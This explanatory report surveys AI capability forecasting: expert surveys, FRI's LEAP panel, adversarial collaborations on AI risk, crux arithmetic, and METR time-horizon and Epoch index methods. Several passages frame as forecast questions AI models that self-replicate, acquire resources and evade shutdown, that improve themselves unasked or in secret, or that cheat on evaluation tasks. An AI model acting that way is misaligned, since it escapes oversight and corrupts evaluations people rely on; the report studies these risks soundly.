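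Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but their views on whether it would rapidly speed up technological progress hardly changed. AI Impacts asked them about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60%.

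The survey also asked what had driven AI progress over the previous decade. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the price of computation had fallen half as much, and least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. This is almost the opposite of Kaplan's account of recent years, in which algorithms dominate. But the two cover different periods, and so many respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

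### Who replies

If 15% of researchers answer, the other 85% could hold quite different opinions. An older poll shows how much this can matter. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human:

| Group | Share who replied | Median date for a 50% chance |
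|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 65% | 2040 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 |

The people most committed to AGI were also the most likely to reply, perhaps partly because Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the conferences they attended. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and the overall median was 2040, at least eight years earlier than any other group's median. Toby Walsh made the same criticism in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) and set out to survey many more specialists in AI and robotics, whom he expected to be more cautious.

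To limit bias from non-response, AI Impacts kept its invitations vague about the subject and offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Grace and colleagues then checked whether non-response had skewed the results and found no large effect. Citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference to the forecasts, but where respondents had taken their first degree did. Those who had taken it in Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than everyone else did, so a sample with more of them would have produced an earlier date even if no individual forecast had changed.

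### The three quarters who doubted scaling

Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of those who answered the question on AGI thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. AAAI surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and got 475 responses. About two thirds came from academia and 19% from corporate research, and roughly a fifth of respondents were students.

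These responses are good evidence that only a minority of the mostly academic researchers who answered were confident in scaling. They don't show when AGI will arrive, because the question didn't specify a date. Hassabis, who thinks one or two breakthroughs may be missing, could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI within three years, while Marcus could have given the same answer and expected no AGI this decade.

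Ukrainska Pravda nevertheless turned the answer into a forecast, stating in the headline of *Researchers warn* that AGI "is still a long way off". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* instead narrowed the subject from "current AI approaches" to language models, which are only a part of them.

The meaning of "current" has also changed since AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The first reasoning models were just appearing then, so some respondents may have been judging the older, narrower claim about larger pretraining runs.

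The answers on reasoning also hint at what respondents thought was missing. Of those who took these questions, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what a system needs to reason like a human, which is close to Marcus's position. But respondents chose which topics to answer. 55% took reasoning, 31% took robots and other embodied AI, and 36% took the questions in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share took the AGI questions, the 76% figure is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 260 people.

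A question with a date can produce a much more even split. In autumn 2023, for *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 231 experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived. Of those surveyed, 49% thought this unlikely and 45% thought it likely.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect forecasts that events can later prove wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on policy. The same questions go to about 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to some 1,400 members of the American public. Experts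 spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Dropout has been modest so far, as FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, about four fifths of the panel.

On many questions LEAP collects a low, a middle and a high estimate from each person. Someone might think it equally likely that AI will assist more or less than 18% of American work hours in 2030, but see only a one in four chance that the figure will be below 9%. (Those were the median expert's answers.) This lets the institute separate each person's doubt from disagreement between people. The usual way to do so is a formula for variance, a measure of spread:

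total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's central forecasts

Murphy and colleagues found that, over the whole set of questions, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. Two experts would produce nearly the same split if one expected 10% and the other 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each expert's own variance would be 25. Their central forecasts would each be 5 points from the average, so the variance between them would also be 25.

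A person's profession explains very little of the disagreement. In 408 comparisons between pairs of the four expert groups on individual questions, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were not noticeably more excited. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence about whether staff at the leading laboratories differ from everyone else.

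The spread among experts is far larger. The top quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with recent AI methods to make up more than half of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. A quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. The public expected slower progress on most questions, with a median of 10% for assisted work hours, but its forecasts overlap heavily with those of the experts. A randomly chosen expert predicted faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than expected by chance.

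### What the panel thought in 2026

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the AI proofs of the autumn. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a stricter description, which is beating top human performance. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year they would expect this if it happened.

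The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the later 2050s. These figures are rough, since the median probability and the median year may not come from the same people. The forecast is still decades later than Hassabis's October estimate, although his definition of AGI is in some ways harder to meet.

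The same wave included a question repeated from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. It used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact, 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected impact, 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
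| When AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | |

In 2025 the superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, but by the following spring they expected faster progress on both AGI and long software tasks. Individual forecasts also changed more than the averages show. Over those nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, though all had seen the same new models released. Later in 2026 the panel turned to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covered health and wealth.

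LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In the first wave, FRI asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which FRI misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will fall between "moderate" and "rapid", and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 25%, even though they see no chance that most of the panel will. Readers spotted the error and FRI corrected its text, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, but copies with the old wording are still online.

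### What the written reasons add

Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and by November 2025 these explanations totalled 1.7 million words. Murphy and colleagues used them to look for the mechanisms behind fast and slow forecasts. Panellists can give the same number while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked for forecasts that bear on the idea that AI could set off an explosion of capabilities by improving AI. On such a question, someone who expects agents to speed up research greatly until chips run short might give the same figure as someone who expects little speed-up and plenty of chips.

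Forecasts can also differ because people interpret a question differently. In the drug forecasts, some of the gap between 10% and 50% could reflect different views on how much AI involvement counts as discovery, or on how long clinical trials will take, rather than disagreement about AI itself. Short summaries leave out these details. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's blog post made the superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI overtaking human forecasters, when the full report was more guarded.

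Better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues trace it to different views on whether current approaches can scale far enough, how quickly capabilities will then rise, and how fast the effects will spread. They observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. This is the reviewers' judgement, not a measurement, but it fits well with the small differences between professions in LEAP.

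A survey can show how beliefs are distributed, such as that laboratory leaders' dates were far from typical of experts in spring 2026, but it can't show who is right. The leaders may know something from unreleased models, while the panel has less to gain commercially from its forecasts. The median can also mislead. If half a panel expects AI to improve itself to AGI by 2030 and the other half expects no AGI before 2070, the median falls around 2050, a date neither half believes in. FRI can publish both halves' reasons side by side, but people filling in a questionnaire don't have to respond to the other side's reasons.

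## Debates designed to find the crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to debate whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's case fairly and then agree on what evidence would change each side's view. Because of the 2100 horizon, the results provide little direct evidence about the next few years. The project is still relevant here because the institute developed a way to measure how much a crux matters and recorded how far the two sides agreed about the period to 2030.

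*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every fortnight each participant had a video call with an opponent, summarised the opponent's view and tried to think of events by 2030 that would change one of their minds. This produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each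 and four that took about an hour.

The forecasts hardly moved. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with even that drop, since three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after GPT-4. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group listed them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The organisers wonder, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, how much of such beliefs comes from explicit argument and how much from worldviews that people find hard to put into words.

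Scientists who try this format in other fields also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What a crux is worth

To measure a crux, each person has to give three numbers: the chance that the proposed crux *C* happens, the chance of the larger event *U* if it does, and the chance of *U* if it doesn't. Together they fix the person's overall forecast:

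P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that AI research will be mostly automated by the end of 2028, and B thinks the chance is 20%. Someone proposes as a crux whether, by the end of 2027, agents at a leading laboratory will complete most week-long research tasks without help.

| | Chance of the crux | Automation if it happens | Automation if it doesn't | Overall forecast |
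|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Gap | | 30 points | 20 points | 50 points |

Whatever the agents do, A and B will end up closer together. The expected gap between them depends on how likely the crux is, which they disagree about. A's probability of 0.8 gives an expected gap of 28 points, and B's 0.25 gives 22.5. Rosenberg and colleagues compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 3, so the mean is √(4 × 1/3), or about 1.15. That is a probability of 54%, which gives an expected gap of about 25 points. The crux would therefore settle half the disagreement. The other half is about what the crux implies, because even after watching agents do week-long tasks, A would think automation 80% likely and B only 50%.

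Now suppose they consider whether a model will set a new record on a well-known coding benchmark in 2027. Both think this is 90% likely. A would move to 72% if it happened and 52% if it didn't, while B would move to 22% or 2%. These numbers are consistent with the same overall forecasts. The gap stays at 50 points either way because they expect the same thing and interpret it in the same way. The result would still be informative, since each of them would drop 18 points if no model set a record.

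Rosenberg and colleagues measure each property separately. *Value of information* is how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. *Value of discrimination* is how much two people should expect the answer to shrink the gap between their forecasts, and it is negative if they should expect the gap to grow. The team calculated both on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

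### The best cruxes the two groups found

The strongest question was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. It would do very little to resolve the disagreement between the middle pair, aliased Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would be about 19 points.

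Their combined odds make a positive finding 22% likely, and a plain average of the two gaps is 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, using their logarithmic measure, report 21.5. By either figure, the best crux removes only about a twentieth of the gap, mainly because Yael would be less worried if the finding were negative. The second-best crux, whether the computation needed for top performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month, would remove 1.4% of the median pair's disagreement.

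Part of the explanation is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already averages out to 0.1%. People who disagree about the next few years of AI usually hold less extreme forecasts, so a good crux could change their views much more. Better questions may also exist. In related work, the institute interviewed AI experts to generate questions about the same risk. Based on the answers of a panel of eight superforecasters, these questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

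The two groups were much closer on some near-term questions than their forecasts of catastrophe would suggest:

| Event by 2030 | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a set standard in coding | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% |
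| The hundredfold efficiency gain within a month | 15% | 2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |

The sceptics expected slightly more than their opponents from AI in coding and mathematics. The two groups also gave similar median probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. They disagreed about whether AI would improve itself or escape control. The groups were small and most of the answers took ten minutes, but the results show that someone can be very sceptical about catastrophe without being sceptical about capabilities.

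The proofs of 2026 look like the kind of event the mathematics question was about. Judging by the forecasts, they should hardly have affected the dispute. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it didn't. The median sceptic put it at 0.12% if AI solved them and 0.10% if it didn't.

### Two exchanges about the nearer future

Two other exchanges were less formal but dealt directly with capabilities. In April 2025 one group published *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up rapidly. The same month Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect gradual economic improvement like that which followed earlier inventions. That November, the two sides set out what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027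 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk. They accept that AI short of "strong AGI" will behave like a normal technology, and that strong AGI would not if somebody built and deployed it soon.

This turns much of a dispute about worldviews into a question about capability and timing. Kapoor and the other four authors also agreed that AI would matter about as much as the internet or more, that nobody has solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They wanted developers to be transparent, independent auditors to check them, and governments to watch for AI improving itself in secret. They agreed that AI might still fail at routine tasks at the end of the decade, though the *AI 2027* side was allowing for this possibility, not forecasting it.

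Most of these points are about policy. People can favour audits because they expect superintelligence by 2030 or because they expect ordinary software to fail in ordinary ways, so agreement on audits reveals little about what either side expects. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had earlier given the *AI 2027* side's objections to the other essay. It rejected the claims that advanced AI, once it exists, will spread slowly, that strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress, and that superintelligence is impossible or close to meaningless. After the joint statement, the sides still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might arrive and what would slow it down.

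According to a commenter under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Public critics seldom offer a test with a date. The period is almost over, and agents now complete whole programming projects, but people can still disagree about whether they are "fairly general" or work "out of the box". In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani called AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they still expected human organisations to set the pace.

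Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had a more technical argument in early 2025, on a four-hour podcast from Epoch AI, where both then worked. Barnett expected US economic growth to exceed 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected that in 30 to 35. They were predicting the same milestone and had access to the same data, so a difference in definitions or information can't explain much of the gap.

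Erdil and Barnett disagreed most about agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when things change. Erdil pointed out that models had gone from almost nothing to an elite level in mathematics within a few years without a similar improvement in everyday competence. He suspected that such competence is harder to build because evolution spent so much longer refining it, a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Barnett had also watched agents get stuck in "dumb loops" while using a web browser. But he had seen the right method and enough computation produce breakthroughs in games, language and mathematics, and thought large-scale reinforcement learning might do the same for agency within a few years.

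Barnett thought perhaps one or two major obstacles remained. Erdil expected more, including some that nobody could see yet, because solving one problem in AI had often exposed another. He also doubted that developers, who had increased training computation about a billionfold in a decade, could keep up that pace. He thought a further thousandfold increase by 2030 might produce only one more broad ability, which might not be agency.

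Erdil supported his view with puzzles by Colin Fraser. In one, a model has to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, and if a file is empty, so are all the lower-numbered ones. The password must be in the last file, but models searched at random. In another, finding the password earns $3 and opening each of ten files costs $1. Searching until the password is found costs more than $5 on average, so it makes sense not to start, but models did. Erdil took these failures as signs of a deep gap, since solving the puzzles takes hardly any knowledge or memory. Barnett thought further training could fix them.

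Barnett also asked why Erdil, who kept shortening his forecast, didn't shorten it further right away. Erdil had recently moved from about 40 years to 30 for AI that could do any remote job, because he had underestimated progress in mathematics and the growth of laboratories' revenue. The challenge is fair, because someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Erdil replied that mathematics and revenue had surprised him but agency had not.

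On agency, Barnett's view has held up better so far. Erdil saw no clear upward trend in general agentic ability, but METR's time horizons have since grown many times longer, at least on tasks that are mostly software. This weakens his argument about hidden bottlenecks less, because that argument implies that another obstacle will take agency's place. It is hard to test unless he names the obstacle in advance. Despite his long timelines, Erdil soon left Epoch with Barnett to help found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

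Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, lists such arguments in *Unresolved debates about the future of AI* (2025): how far the current paradigm can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future systems will still be tools. Erdil and Barnett were mostly arguing about the paradigm. *AI 2027* differs from Kapoor and Narayanan on self-improvement and on whether AI will remain a tool. Toner's questions are too broad to be cruxes unless someone ties them to dated events on which people would give different odds.

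### Asking a language model for the cruxes

Finding those events is hard, and AI might be able to help. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can foresee the cruxes of their own forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they can foresee what divides human forecasters.

Reber and colleagues had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus about 30 times each. A model then compared the forecasts in pairs and listed factual questions, or cruxes, on which they disagreed. Separately, a model that had seen none of the forecasts predicted what those cruxes would be. For each event, the team pooled up to 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes, grouped equivalent ones, and counted how many groups contained both kinds.

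In basketball only 13.4% of groups did, compared with 39.2% if the "predicted" and "actual" labels were shuffled at random. On Metaculus the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Scores below chance mean that the predicted cruxes resembled one another more than they resembled the real ones. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts actually divided over questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the shortfall by about a third, but only because the chance figure fell. Reading the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many of them. In basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, against 25.1% by chance.

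The predictions came from small models, and the scoring gives a trivial crux the same weight as a decisive one, so the results may understate what a stronger model could do. CruxBench, another 2026 test, instead scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a method that picks the timing at random.

People also misjudge which questions will matter. The 2023 collaboration's organisers expected American economic growth to be an important crux for AI risk, as many commentators do. But the median person in each group would not have changed their forecast at all in response to 4% growth, or to AI writing academic reviews and popular apps on its own.

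### Why the answer often changes so little

Some disagreements begin with assumptions that no event in the next few years will test. Both groups in the 2023 study reasoned that an outcome is unlikely if many things must happen to bring it about. The sceptics applied this rule to human extinction, while the concerned group applied it to human survival. Forecasters of AI capabilities face a similar choice between extending the recent trend in AI and using the slower history of other technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they and the *AI 2027* authors struggle to find a middle ground partly because it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

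Such assumptions also affect how people interpret events. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts of the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecast. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. Both camps were divided on this, so the growth figures would not bring these people into agreement, however precisely the question defined growth.

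Often both sides already expect the evidence, as A and B do with the benchmark record. In the Asterisk statement, both sides agreed that AI would probably max out most existing benchmarks soon. Each new record since has fitted both accounts. Supporters of *AI 2027* can cite it as another step on the path it forecasts, and Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that they always expected AI to master benchmarks well before businesses changed.

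People also predict changes in their own opinions poorly. The concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would not change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts when governments began to take an interest in AI. They also gave inconsistent answers when asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI killed people on two occasions, with more deaths the second time. In the ten-minute version of the question, their median forecast rose to 37%. After about an hour's thought, it was 17%, lower than their forecast if the deaths never happened.

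Trust was another obstacle. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so a change in their opinion was no reason to change his own.

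## Benchmark trends and what they measure

A trend is more useful in these disputes than another benchmark record because forecasters can extrapolate it to a future date. Most benchmarks are too short-lived to support such forecasts. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of AI systems in 2035 because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

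METR's time horizon avoids this by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, a critique in Transformer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR hires professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. If METR has no successful attempt, someone with relevant knowledge usually estimates the length.

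METR counts a task as long only if it is one coherent piece of work. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

AI agents then try each task at least six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated. For each model, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

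P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable, and then reads off the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes if *β* is 0.6, and 3 hours if *β* is 1.

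These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might need only two or three hours for a task that takes a person 12.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025). It has enlarged or replaced its tasks since then, and the estimated pace has risen:

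| Reported | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | about 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new tasks | up to 27 hours | about 3.6 months |

Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, or one every four months. This is only a rough check on the trend because the tasks behind the two figures differ.

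The choice of tasks can change the trend as well as the level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes, although the models were the same. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023.

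Each model's horizon is much less certain than the chart's smooth line suggests. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample. The resulting interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement extremely noisy (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals overlap substantially even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart. This overlap somewhat overstates the uncertainty about how the two models compare, because both took many of the same tasks and an unrepresentative selection would tend to push both horizons in the same direction.

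The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes humans twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same.

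An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones would change METR's estimate of the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and METR would be underestimating growth. The opposite error is also likely, since the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose lengths METR overestimated.

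### What the doubling time does to a forecast

If the trend continues, the wait for a given horizon is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Starting from 27 hours, a year of doubling every 3.6 months gives 3.3 doublings and a horizon of about 270 hours. Doubling every seven months gives 1.7 doublings and about 89 hours. The difference in dates grows with the target:

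| Target for the 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Four working weeks (160 hours) | 9 months (August 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months (about October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

Two forecasters can therefore agree about today's models and the milestone and still disagree by 21 months about when a model will do a year's work. Errors in the estimate of today's horizon matter less. If the true horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, each date in the table becomes one doubling time later, which is 3.6 or 7 months.

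The choice between the two rates depends on what caused the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that a laboratory could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of the laboratory's computation, by moving resources from elsewhere, but that once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total computation. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, though the forecast period has another year left. Faster algorithms or AI's own contribution to research could also offset the slowdown.

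Different estimates of the doubling time can't explain the largest disagreements. Even with a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would pass ten working years by the middle of 2032, while the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. Someone with that forecast presumably expects the trend to break, or doubts that a long horizon on METR's tasks would amount to AGI.

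### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on the method in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fitting procedure estimates the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce the full set of known scores.

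A third model makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If each benchmark has a slope of 0.2, the third model's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the old one.

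The size of a point on Epoch AI's scale is a convention. The predicted scores would be the same if every distance on the scale were doubled and every slope halved, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A point doesn't correspond to an hour of work or a percentage of a job, and a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index is the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. In the ECI, that equality depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A different shape could change the distances between models without changing their order. Lewis accepts that the order is roughly right.

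His objection applies to claims of acceleration. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That estimate depends on recent points being worth as much as earlier ones. Time horizons are easier to interpret because they use real units, and anyone can picture 27 hours of work. But going from one hour to two may not require the same improvement as going from 100 hours to 200, so a straight line on METR's chart doesn't prove that the underlying ability is growing steadily either.

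Forecasters sometimes convert scores on a capability index into time horizons. Naam's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR tested. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is not far above METR's direct measurement of up to 27 hours. However, Naam's rule describes a past correlation, so it becomes less reliable for models beyond the range METR tested.

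The index also depends on a supply of hard tests. With a slope of 0.2, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.8%, and one 40 points above it should score almost 100%. A few faulty questions would hide the difference between them.

### Human hours and half-successes

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in 2025 that how long a task takes a person is a poor measure of how difficult it is for a machine. In the later *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its main plot points sensibly. People find this easy, but he doubts that a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks could do it.

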